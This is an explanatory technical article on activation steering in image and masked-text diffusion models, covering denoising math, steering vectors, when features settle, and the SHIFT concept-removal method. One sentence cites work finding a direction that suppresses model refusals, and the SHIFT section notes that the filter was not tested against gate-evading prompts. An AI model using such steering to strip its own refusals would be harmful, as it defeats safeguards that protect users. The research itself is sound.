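# Activation steering of diffusion models and the choice of denoising step

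## What does it mean to steer a denoising model?

Diffusion models generate images, video or text by starting from pure corruption and removing it over many steps. To train one, engineers corrupt real examples by varying amounts and have a neural network learn to undo the corruption. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a learned process that reverses it. In images, the corruption is random noise. In text models such as LLaDA and Dream, blanks called mask tokens replace words. The term "denoising model" covers both.

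Activation steering changes the output of a trained network without retraining it. Each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to them or removes one from them. Researchers developed the technique on autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time from left to right. The code is easy to adapt to denoising models. Choosing when to steer is harder, because a denoising model can be steered at every denoising step, and different steps may do different work.

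### Removing noise from an image

Call the clean image x_0 and a random noise pattern of the same size ε. The noise level t says how much of the mixture is noise:

x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε

At t = 1 the input is all noise, and at t = 0 it is the finished image. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) trains text-to-image models on this straight-line mixture. In these models x_0 is a compressed version of the image, which a separate network turns back into pixels at the end. Other diffusion models follow the same principle but mix image and noise in different proportions.

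The denoising network receives x_t, the noise level and the prompt. It predicts the velocity v = ε − x_0, the rate at which x_t changes as t rises. Many models predict the noise ε instead, but the two predictions are mostly interchangeable, because x_t and v together determine both the noise and the clean image. The noise is x_t + (1 − t)v, and the clean image is x_t − tv. *h-Flow* (2026), an image-editing method, builds on this estimate of the clean image. For example, a pixel with x_0 = 0.8 and ε = −0.4 has a noisy value of 0.2 and a velocity of −1.2 at t = 0.5, and 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) gives back 0.8.

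To generate an image, a program called the sampler starts from random noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves a short way against the predicted velocity until t = 0. A step of width Δ replaces x_t with x_t − Δv. For the pixel above, a step of 0.1 from t = 0.5 gives 0.32, which is exactly the mixture at t = 0.4. If the prediction were perfect, one step of width 1 would be enough, but the network cannot predict perfectly from pure noise, where nothing yet distinguishes one possible picture from another. As Esser and colleagues note, the best it can do there is predict the average of the data. The sampler therefore takes many short steps, and the network makes a new prediction from a slightly clearer input each time. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 steps on the open image model SD3.5-M.

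Each of those steps often involves two runs of the network. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with a condition, such as a class label or a prompt, and with an empty condition in its place. The sampler then obtains one prediction of each kind and combines them:

v = v_empty + w(v_prompt − v_empty)

A weight w of 0 ignores the prompt and a weight of 1 uses the ordinary prompted prediction. Anything above 1 exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes, which, according to Lai and colleagues, ties the image more closely to the prompt and typically costs variety. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight that is lower by one.)

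With guidance, the effect of steering depends on which predictions are shifted. Meral and colleagues point out that guidance multiplies a change in the prompted prediction by w and a change in the empty-prompt prediction by 1 − w. At w = 4, the factors are 4 and −3, so shifting both predictions by the same amount changes the guided prediction by that amount, while shifting only the prompted prediction changes it by four times as much.

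Two network designs matter here, the U-Net and the diffusion transformer. A U-Net is a convolutional network that processes the image at several scales and takes in the prompt through separate cross-attention layers. A diffusion transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them as tokens, and many recent versions run these through the same attention layers as the prompt's tokens. In *What Concepts Lie Within?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the field's move from U-Nets to diffusion transformers and warn that many techniques that relied on the U-Net's separate cross-attention layers do not transfer.

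### Filling in a masked text

A word cannot fade gradually into noise as a pixel can. Masked diffusion language models hide words instead. The best-known open example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch. For each training text the procedure draws a noise level t at random between 0 and 1 and replaces every token, independently, with a mask token with probability t. A transformer then predicts the missing tokens. It attends in both directions, so the end of a sentence can inform a guess about the beginning. The training loss is

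L = −E[ (1/t) · Σ log p(x_0^i | x_t) ], with the sum running over masked positions i only.

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Only masked positions contribute to the loss. The factor 1/t compensates for having fewer masks at low noise. At t = 0.1, only about a tenth of the positions are masked, so the loss at each is multiplied by ten. When Nie and colleagues later trained LLaDA to follow instructions, they masked only the answer and left the user's prompt visible.

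Generation starts from a row of masks after the prompt. At every step the network guesses all the masked tokens at once, and the sampler keeps some of the guesses and masks the rest again. To go from noise level t to a lower level s, it masks again a share s/t of the new guesses. Suppose a user asks about the evening boat, each word is one token, and the model fills in a six-word answer over three steps:

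| Step | t at the start | Input | Guess | Newly kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | The train leaves at noon today | leaves, at |
| 2 | 2/3 | □ □ leaves at □ □ | The ferry leaves at noon tonight | The, ferry |
| 3 | 1/3 | The ferry leaves at □ □ | The ferry leaves at six tonight | six, tonight |

At the first step, the sampler masks 2/3 of its guesses again, or four words of six. At the second step it masks (1/3)/(2/3), or half, of the four new guesses, and at the third it masks none. It discards the guesses "train" and "noon" completely. "Leaves" survives from the first step on because LLaDA's sampler never reopens a position it has filled. The remasking rule determines which guesses to keep, either at random or by highest probability, and this choice also interacts with steering.

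For longer answers, LLaDA's instruction-following version usually divides the answer into blocks of, say, 32 tokens and completes them from left to right, running the full guess-and-mask loop inside each one. In one test, Nie and colleagues gave the model 512 tokens and 256 steps, or 16 blocks of 16 steps, with two tokens settled per step. The blocks are needed because the training answers ended in long runs of an end-of-text token, and without blocks a sampler that favours confident guesses fills the answer with that token.

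### Where steering vectors come from

A transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token position, and every layer adds its output to it. In LLaDA, this vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Steering usually changes this vector, partly because all later computation uses it.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Run the network on examples that have some property and on examples that lack it, record the activations at one layer and one position, average each group, and subtract:

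d = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two polite prompts give (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two rude ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The method assumes that the two groups differ in politeness and little else. If the polite prompts are also longer, the vector will reflect prompt length too.

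There are two common ways to use v. Addition pushes an activation along the direction by a chosen steering strength α:

h' = h + αv

Projection removes whatever the activation already has along the direction, which the product h·v measures when v has length one:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Here is what each does to three activations, with α = 5:

| Activation h | h·v | After addition | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
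| (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | (2, 6) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (7, 1) | (4, −3) |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, however much "politeness" it had. Projection removes the politeness each activation has, so the third, which has none, stays the same. A second addition doubles the shift, while a second projection changes nothing. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) adds the raw difference, whereas *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) first scales it to length one. With the raw vector (3, 4), a strength α of 1 has the same effect as a strength of 5 with v, so values of α from different papers can be compared only if the lengths of the vectors are known.

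Sparse autoencoders provide steering directions without anyone choosing a property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, and then to reconstruct the activation from them. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on LLaDA and Dream with about 16,000 features each, and for their steering tests used versions in which 80 features are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, and steering again means adding that direction. Someone then has to find out what each feature represents. Wang and colleagues had one language model describe the texts that activate a feature, then checked whether a second could use the description to identify other such texts. Meral and colleagues use neither contrasting examples nor features, and instead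 train the vector itself by gradient descent until it has the desired effect.

Shnaidman and colleagues trace steering back to work on autoregressive models. Turner and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt, such as "hate" from "love", and showed that adding the difference to the residual stream could shift the sentiment or topic of a model's output. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged such differences over sets of contrasting examples and added the result after the prompt, with an adjustable strength, in the chat version of Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared harmful with harmless requests and found a single direction that could suppress or induce refusals. Shnaidman and colleagues later adapted this method to text diffusion.

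### The choice that denoising adds

Steering a denoising model, like steering an autoregressive one, requires choosing a layer, a set of token positions and a strength, but some of these choices have new options. The positions in a masked text include the prompt, the tokens already filled in, and the masks. Wang and colleagues steer every position in Dream but only the masked ones in LLaDA. In a diffusion transformer like SD3.5-M, the choice is between image tokens and prompt tokens, and also between the two guidance runs. Strength is still a compromise, because stronger steering brings out the concept but can ruin the sentence. Wang and colleagues account for this in their score, which is the gain in the concept plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model.

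An image generator also has parts outside the denoising loop. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, lists the text encoder and the final decoder as places to intervene, alongside the U-Net and the noisy image. The encoder normally runs once before denoising starts, and the decoder runs once after it ends. Steering the denoising network requires a schedule, which is a rule for which steps receive the vector and how strongly.

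Wang and colleagues contrast this with autoregressive steering, which they describe as a single intervention in a left-to-right pass. This is slightly oversimplified, because the vector is usually added again for every token the model generates, as Cheng and colleagues do. But each position normally passes through the network only once, after the text to its left is finished, whereas a denoising model passes the whole output through the network at every step. Steering all positions at one layer therefore adds the vector 256 times per position when a 512-token answer is generated in 256 steps, compared with once in a typical autoregressive model. For SD3.5-M with guidance, there are 80 additions per position, because each of the 40 steps runs the network twice.

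The network recomputes its activations at each step from the current state of the text or image, so a vector added at step 1 is no longer in the residual stream at step 2. It affects later steps only through the partly finished output. If a steering vector had led the sampler to keep "train" at the first step of the ferry example, the later steps would have written a sentence about a train, with or without further steering.

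For image models, we can calculate how much the timing of steering should matter from the step widths alone. Suppose a vector changes the predicted velocity by the same amount δ at every step and the network does not react to the altered image. The step widths add up to 1, so the finished image changes by −δ, and each step contributes in proportion to its width. Steering from t = 1 to t = 0.75 therefore produces a quarter of the change, as does steering from t = 0.25 to t = 0. If steering over the first interval has a much larger effect than steering over the second, either the vector changes the velocity more in the first interval or the network is responding to an input that steering has already altered.

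Early steps come at the start of generation, when the input is mostly noise or masks and t is near 1. Late steps come near the end, when t is near 0. Papers differ in the direction they number steps. For example, *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the share of tokens filled in, so its 0.3 corresponds to a noise level of 0.7.

The share of steps completed doesn't always match the share of noise removed. LLaDA's sampler spaces its steps evenly by default, but the SD3.5-M sampler used by Meral and colleagues spends half its steps on the first quarter of the denoising path. When they divide its 40 steps into an early and a late half, the border therefore falls at t = 0.75. When a model generates text in blocks, each block starts fully masked, so a long answer has early steps throughout. Shnaidman and colleagues therefore test two schedules, one that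 steers the first few steps of every block and one that steers the first few steps of the first block only.

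## Why would early steps settle coarse content and late steps detail?

Researchers generally expect the early steps of an image diffusion model to fix a picture's composition and the late steps to fill in its texture. In 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel added a little noise to images, removed it with a diffusion model, and saw only low-level features change, according to *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024). *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) cites the paper on Prompt-to-Prompt (Hertz and colleagues, 2022), a method for editing images through the cross-attention layers, as an early report that coarse structure forms in the first steps. A short calculation shows why a feature's size should affect when it is settled.

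### Large features emerge from the noise first

Suppose a region of N pixels is either lighter than average by an amount a or darker by the same amount, and the random noise has a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel. At noise level t, each pixel in the region carries a signal of size (1 − t)a and noise of typical size t. Adding up the pixels multiplies the signal by N. The noise partly cancels, because it is independent from pixel to pixel, and grows only by √N. The ratio of signal to noise in the sum is therefore

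a√N · (1 − t)/t

This ratio exceeds 1 once t falls below

t* = a√N / (1 + a√N)

At a faint contrast of a = 0.1, a region of 100 × 100 pixels has N = 10,000 and a√N = 10, so t* is 0.91. A spot of 3 × 3 pixels with the same contrast has N = 9 and a√N = 0.3, so t* is 0.23. In a run of 40 equal steps, the large region would emerge during the fourth step and the small spot during the 31st.

A ratio of 1 is a convention, and nothing sudden happens there. The table shows how well an ideal observer, who knows which pixels to add up, could guess whether the region is light or dark:

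| Chance of a correct guess | Signal-to-noise ratio | t for 10,000 pixels | t for 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1/3 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 84% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

At t = 0.77, when the large region is almost certain, a guess about the small spot is right only 54% of the time.

The argument so far concerns adding noise to a finished image, whereas generation has no finished image to start from. It still applies because a well-trained sampler passes through the same distribution of noisy images as the noising process, in reverse. If a noisy image gives no hint whether the region will be light or dark, then light and dark pictures share roughly the same noisy states, and the sampler can still end in either. Once the noisy states differ, the two outcomes lie on separate paths. Until then, the network predicts a blend of the possibilities. *DiffusionBrowser* (Hong,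 Ge and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a tiny model trained on four-frame videos of a single dot that moves left, moves right or stays still. Early in generation, the model's predicted clean video overlaid several of these motions.

The calculation leaves out several factors. Contrast matters as much as the square root of the size, so a 3 × 3 spot with ten times the contrast of a faint 30 × 30 region emerges at the same time, t = 0.75. A real network also has to work out which pixels belong together, which makes its task harder than the ideal observer's. The prompt makes the task easier, since "a beach at night" rules out most light skies before denoising begins. Features also depend on one another, so the position of a horse's body helps predict where its hooves will be. In SD3.5-M, N counts the values of the compressed image, and some of the finest texture comes from the final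 decoder.

### Theory and tests of critical windows

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derive nearly the same threshold with methods from statistical physics. They consider images from two classes, such as pandas and seashores, and ask when a generated image joins one of them. Let Λ be the variance of the training images along the direction in which they vary most. If the difference between the classes causes most of that variation, Λ is about a²N, the square of the a√N above. They multiply the image by e^(−τ) after noising for a time τ, and place the split where

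Λe^(−2τ) = 1

In other words, the classes separate when the signal variance that remains equals a noise variance of about 1. Biroli and colleagues calculated Λ for five sets of images, each with two classes. Converted to noise level t, their predictions are:

| Image set | Numbers per image | Λ | Predicted split (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 3.05 | 0.59 |
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 0.72 |
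| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 12.11 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 0.80 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 0.89 |

The two ImageNet rows let us check the formula. The larger version has four times as many numbers per image, and its Λ is four times as large, as a²N implies.

To test the predictions, they trained a diffusion model on each set, stopped generation partway, made two copies of the unfinished image, and completed each copy with different random noise. A classifier then checked whether the two results were in the same class. Copies made very early agreed half the time, which is chance, and copies made late agreed almost always. Agreement rose near the predicted point on all five sets. The models were small and knew only two classes each, so the test is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number in a commercial image generator.

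Li and Chen extended the argument to many overlapping groups of images. In their theory, the farther apart two groups are, the higher the noise level at which they separate. In the example above, the light and dark versions are 2a√N apart. If the groups are nested, say animals, then cats, then brown cats, generation passes through a series of "critical windows", short stretches of denoising in which the possible outcomes narrow from a larger group to a smaller one. Their proof needs assumptions about the shape of each group. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removed these assumptions and proved the result for any sampler that reverses a gradual loss of information, including those of masked and autoregressive text models.

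Many image samplers, including the simple one for SD3.5-M described earlier, add no new noise after the start, so two copies of an unfinished image develop identically. Every property would therefore count as decided before the first step. Li and Chen avoid this by adding fresh noise to a finished image, up to a chosen level, and denoising it again. If a property usually survives, the noisy image at that level still determines it.

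They applied this test to 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open text-to-image model, on a 500-step scale. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, labelled each car's background, size and colour intensity. The share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25 percentage points when the added noise increased from the equivalent of 480 steps to 490. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15 points between 470 and 490. Colour changed more gradually, mostly between 450 and 470. Background was therefore settled between about steps 10 and 20, counted from the start of generation, and colour between about steps 30 and 50.

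That order fits the theory, but all three windows lie in the first tenth of the run, so the experiment shows an order among fairly coarse properties and gives little evidence about what late steps do. A second test, on 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, found a later window. Agreement on the person's apparent gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% as noise increased from 80 to 84 steps on a 100-step scale, which suggests that the model settles apparent gender between about denoising steps 16 and 20.

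### Readable, changeable and settled

The statement "layout forms early" can mean that layout is readable, changeable or settled at an early step. A property is readable at a step if a probe, a small predictor trained on the network's activations, can predict that property of the finished image. It is changeable if an intervention at that step alters it in the finished image as intended. It is settled if interventions from that step on no longer alter it. Commitment is the point after which a property is largely settled, and a probe alone can't locate it.

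Hong and colleagues trained linear probes at many steps and layers of Wan 2.1, an open video model run for 50 steps. The probes predicted the finished video's ordinary colour picture and maps of each surface's distance from the camera, the direction it faces, and its base colour. Coarse geometry appeared around the fifth step. The probes for distance, direction and base colour stopped improving between about the fifth and the fifteenth step, while predictions of the colour picture kept improving to the end. They point out that distance and base colour consist mostly of large, smooth patches, so the signal-to-noise argument predicts this order.

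The activations also contained more information about distance than the model's current prediction of the clean video. After 10% of the steps, Hong and colleagues compared a small decoder trained on the activations with an existing depth estimator applied to that prediction. The decoder scored 16.95 decibels and the depth estimator 11.64, where higher means closer to the target. Part of the gap may arise because the estimator was built for clean video, but someone who watched only the blurry predictions would still think the geometry formed later than it did.

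Tinaz and colleagues found layout readable even earlier. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first, middle and last of 50 steps, and worked out which objects each feature stood for. From the features active during the first step, they predicted where each noun in 5,000 prompts would appear in the finished image. The predicted and actual regions overlapped by about 0.26 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). That is modest, since always guessing the centre of the picture would also score above zero. By the middle step, accuracy had nearly stopped rising. The input at the first step is pure noise, so the ideal observer above would see nothing in it, but the network also receives the prompt, and the starting noise helps to determine where objects end up.

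To test whether layout could still be changed, Tinaz and colleagues amplified an object's features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere, repeating this for ten objects and all four quarters. The object's centre landed in the chosen quarter 80% of the time when they intervened early in the run, 35% midway through and 23% late, compared with 25% by chance. Layout in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore partly readable at the first step but still easy to change early in the run.

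The middle result is less clear than it looks, because the nominal strength was only 400 in the middle steps, compared with 4,000 in the early ones. A stronger intervention might have moved more objects, though the middle interventions were already distorting the pictures. In one case, an attempt to move a large book to the top-left corner turned a teacup there into a second book, while the original book stayed where it was. Intervening at that stage could still change what an object was, even though object positions were largely settled. Style edits succeeded most often in the middle steps (93%, compared with 69% early and 78% late), so intervening earlier is not always better.

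A change to the activations can also fail to last. When Hong and colleagues tried to steer a sphere into a scene, the sphere appeared and then dissolved over the following steps. They suspect that their decoder had pushed the activations into an unusual state.

Another way to test whether content can still change is to switch the prompt partway through without editing the activations. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, did this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 290 pairs of prompts, for example replacing a cat with a tiger, and switched at one of four steps. Earlier switches changed the image more, but this would happen even if all steps mattered equally, because an earlier switch gives the new prompt more steps to act. In a 50-step run, the new prompt has 40 steps if the switch comes after step 10, but only ten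 if it comes after step 40. A fairer test would use the new prompt for the same number of steps at different points in the run and restore the old one afterwards.

A probe often reaches its best accuracy once a property has stopped changing, so the step with the highest probe accuracy may be too late to steer that property.

### Does the argument carry over to masked text?

Masking hides a token completely, so a masked text has no faint signal to add up over many positions. But a property that many tokens share is still easier to infer, because any one of them can reveal it.

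Suppose a sampler reveals a 100-token answer in random order, and each token independently has a 0.2 probability of indicating the topic, as "ferry" or "harbour" would and "the" would not. The probability that none of the first ten revealed tokens indicates the topic is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the probability that at least one does is about 0.89. A detail that depends on one particular token, such as the departure time, has only a 0.10 probability of appearing among the first ten tokens. That probability reaches 0.89 only after 89 tokens.

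The theory of critical windows leads to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues consider two equally likely texts that differ in d positions, under the same random masking as in LLaDA's training. At noise level t, the masked text leaves the choice between them open only if all d differing tokens are hidden, which has probability t^d. That probability is one half at t = 0.5 for texts that differ in one token, but already at t ≈ 0.97 for texts that differ in 20. The number of differing tokens thus plays the same role as the number of pixels in an image. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) also finds that discrete diffusion goes through the same phases as image diffusion. However, it models the data as independent binary variables, whereas words in a sentence depend on one another.

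Both calculations for text depend on random order, and a different order can reverse the result. Li and colleagues prove that, for tokens chosen independently of one another, a designer can make the values settle in any order by choosing the order in which the corruption hides them. As a practical example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model, to complete five unrelated sentences, the first with a choice between a pirate and a ninja and the last with one between pizza and sushi. They then cut its answers off at different points and had the model finish them again, 10,000 times in all. The chance of getting the original answers back jumped exactly where the text first revealed each choice. The choice between pirate and ninja settled before the one between pizza and sushi only because it came earlier in the text.

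LLaDA can also depart from random order by keeping its most confident guesses first. Confidence measures how predictable a token is, and predictable tokens may reveal little about the topic. Suppose the first ten tokens kept are mostly commas and words like "the", each with a 0.02 probability of signalling the topic. The probability that at least one of them signals it is then 0.18 instead of 0.89. LLaDA's runs of end-of-text tokens are an extreme case, since they carry no information about the topic.

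Early steps can also settle details. If a user asks where the 18:40 ferry leaves from, the model may assign "18:40" a higher probability than almost any other word in the answer, and the sampler may keep it at the first step. Generating in blocks has a similar effect, because every detail in the first block is final before the end of the answer is settled.

Even when tokens are revealed in random order, the figure of 0.89 describes only what a reader could learn from the revealed tokens. The topic may be settled before any of them indicates it, if the prompt allows only one plausible topic. It may also still change later, if the tokens revealed so far fit several topics. For example, an answer containing "bank" and "deposit" could still be about rivers. Finding when the topic is settled in a real text model therefore requires measurements with the model's actual prompts and remasking rule.

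## How are steering vectors built for image models, and at which steps are they added?

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited images by shifting the activations at the bottleneck of a U-Net, the middle block where the image representation is smallest. They applied the shift during only part of the sampling run. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit this work with showing that the bottleneck is largely linear, meaning that scaling a single vector gradually changes an attribute of the image.

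Gaintseva, Ma and colleagues (2025) steered the cross-attention layers. Their method, CASteer, takes the mean difference in activations between prompts with and without a concept and applies it to the outputs of those layers. Many diffusion transformers have no separate cross-attention layers, so newer methods intervene elsewhere. Some of these use one vector for the whole run, while others compute a new one for each step. They also differ in when they start steering, with some steering from the first step and others beginning later.

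### Removing a concept with SHIFT

An image generator's nearest equivalent to refusing a request is to draw the picture without the forbidden content, since it can't decline in writing as a chatbot does. The user still gets an image, and nothing in it shows that something is missing.

In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) steered FLUX.1, an open diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. They ran the standard version, FLUX.1-dev, for 28 steps. A distilled version, FLUX.1-schnell, needs only four. In the first 19 blocks of the network, prompt tokens and image tokens have separate residual streams and exchange information through attention. SHIFT steers the prompt tokens as they leave each of these blocks.

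The vectors come from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Konovalova and colleagues used 20 pairs for an object or a style and 135 for nudity. They ran both prompts from the same starting noise, recorded the activations at the first denoising step, subtracted one set from the other, and averaged over the pairs. They did this separately for each of the 512 token positions in each block and scaled every difference to length one. This gives 19 × 512 vectors of 3,072 numbers each, or 57 MB per concept.

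Keeping the positions separate seems to help. In a variant that steered attention outputs, separate vectors lowered the CLIP score for the cartoon dog Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while a single average over positions lowered it only to 22.8. (A lower score means less Snoopy.)

To remove the concept, SHIFT subtracts αv from each activation and then rescales the activation to its original length. For example, subtracting 4 × (0, 1) from (3, 4) gives (3, 0), and rescaling gives (5, 0). The same vectors serve at every step, but the strength varies:

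α = γ · c · p/(1 − p)

Here γ is a fixed base strength. The gate c is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the concept's name, clipped to the range 0 to 0.15. A small linear classifier, trained on the same prompt pairs, estimates the probability p that the concept is still present in the activations. The ratio p/(1 − p) is capped at 20. With γ = 225, a similarity of 0.04 and p = 0.5, the strength is 225 × 0.04 × 1 = 9. If p falls to 0.2 at a later step, the strength falls to 2.25. SHIFT therefore keeps the vector constant and varies its strength according to the image in progress.

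SHIFT also shifts the single CLIP embedding that summarizes the whole prompt. FLUX.1 combines this embedding with the noise level and feeds the result to every block.

Konovalova and colleagues tested nudity removal on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector. They checked image quality on 5,000 ordinary captions. FID, the quality measure, compares a set of generated images with a reference set, and lower is better. The results for FLUX.1-schnell are:

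| Method | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| Concept Ablation (changes the weights) | 342 | 31.81 | 31.25 |
| SHIFT, γ = 250 | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |
| SHIFT without the prompt gate, γ = 30 | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |
| SHIFT without the prompt gate, γ = 35 | 52 | 32.5 | 30.84 |

Concept Ablation was the best of the five methods compared with SHIFT on this model. The detector counts feet, armpits and bellies, which may inflate the totals. Without the category that contains them, detections fell from 200 to 34 at γ = 250, the same 83% reduction.

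The prompt gate often works even when the prompt doesn't name the concept. Only 72 of the I2P prompts name nudity, as judged by a generous list of 133 patterns. On FLUX.1-dev, SHIFT reduced nudity detections by 90% for those prompts and by 73% for the rest. It also removed Snoopy when the prompt said "the Peanuts dog". Konovalova and colleagues did not test prompts optimized to get past the gate. SHIFT also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave it out.

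Steering against seven kinds of inappropriate content at once reduced the share of flagged images from 41% to 14%. Combining the seven vectors was easier than it sounds, because they had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 and so push the activations in nearly the same direction.

### Which steps matter in SHIFT

Konovalova and colleagues also varied the steps, using Snoopy and the four-step model. The right-hand column shows how much pictures of Mickey Mouse changed as a side effect, as an FID against the unsteered pictures:

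| What they steered | Snoopy score | Change in Mickey Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 | – |
| Summary vector only | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| Prompt tokens too, steps 1–2 | 18.8 | 51.4 |
| Prompt tokens too, steps 3–4 | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| Prompt tokens too, all four steps | 18.7 | 51.7 |
| The same, with a new vector for each step | 18.7 | 51.6 |

Steering the prompt tokens in the first two steps produced almost all of the effect. Steering them in the last two steps had no measurable effect on Snoopy or Mickey Mouse, and the small drop from 28.0 to 26.5 matches the effect of the summary vector alone. FLUX.1-schnell normally spaces its four steps evenly, so the first two steps cover as much denoising as the last two, and step width cannot explain the difference.

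The result may mean that Snoopy is settled after two steps, or that the prompt tokens have lost their influence on the picture by then. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis by Mazur and colleagues (2026), in which the share of the computation that passes through the prompt tokens' features fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the fourth. The experiment therefore shows when steering the prompt tokens is useful, but steering the image tokens at steps 3 and 4 might still remove the dog. Nobody has reported testing this for SHIFT.

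In the last two rows of the table, using a new vector for each step gave no advantage over reusing one vector, and Konovalova and colleagues conclude that one vector fits the whole run. But their measurements show that the concept's direction differs most from its first-step direction at steps 3 and 4. Steering has no effect at those steps, so the comparison tests the reused vector only at step 2.

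### Does each step need its own vector?

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, began with a separate vector for every layer and step. They studied choices that the prompt leaves open, such as gender in "a photo of a person", so they had no pair of prompts whose activations they could subtract. Instead, they generated about 3,000 images from such prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, labeled the finished images with a classifier, and trained a linear probe at each layer and step to predict the label from the activations. Each probe's weights, scaled to length one, became a steering vector.

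The probes also showed where to intervene. They were more accurate after self-attention layers, which connect different parts of the image, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. Accuracy peaked near the middle block, the region Kwon and colleagues had edited. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the choice originates in the starting noise and that self-attention then makes scattered cues, such as a hairstyle and lipstick, consistent.

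Zaleska and colleagues tested this by using the vectors to balance the model's output, choosing the steering direction at random for each batch. They measured imbalance as the distance between the observed and desired shares of each group. For gender, the unsteered model scored 0.564, or a split of about 90 to 10. Steering after cross-attention reduced the score to 0.365 (76 to 24), and steering the same blocks after self-attention reduced it to 0.085 (56 to 44). The bottleneck method of Kwon and colleagues reduced it only to 0.408 (79 to 21) and harmed image quality more, according to scores that Zaleska and colleagues took from Shi and colleagues (2025).

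The separate vectors were unnecessary. A single vector derived from five steps gave an imbalance of 0.08 and took a tenth of the time to compute.

Yeung and colleagues made a related comparison with sparse autoencoders, whose sets of features they call dictionaries. Their residualized autoencoder first predicts each activation from the one recorded about ten steps earlier, using a fitted linear rule, and then learns features of whatever the rule misses. They compared it with separate dictionaries for each step, with a dictionary trained on the first recorded step and reused throughout, and with plain mean differences. To make the comparison fair, they measured how much closer each method brought an image to a new prompt when every method had changed the original image by the same visible amount. LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look, supplied that amount. The table gives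 the gain in CLIP similarity with 95% intervals:

| Source of the steering vector | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionary for each step | 0.190 (0.072 to 0.305) | 0.387 (0.228 to 0.530) |
| Residualized dictionary | 0.184 (0.058 to 0.304) | 0.337 (0.195 to 0.489) |
| Plain mean differences | 0.139 (0.018 to 0.259) | 0.319 (0.157 to 0.486) |
| First-step dictionary, reused | 0.135 (0.010 to 0.252) | 0.251 (0.076 to 0.413) |

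The reused dictionary has the lowest gains here, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be due to chance. This method reused the features but recalculated their mixture at six points in the run, so even its vector was not constant, and the experiment does not show how well a fixed vector would work.

Reuse works partly because activations change slowly. In the layer Yeung and colleagues studied in Stable Diffusion 1.5, copying the normalized activation from about ten steps earlier accounted for 57% of the variance, compared with 67% for the fitted rule. Meral and colleagues likewise use a constant set of vectors to imitate a model tuned by reinforcement learning.

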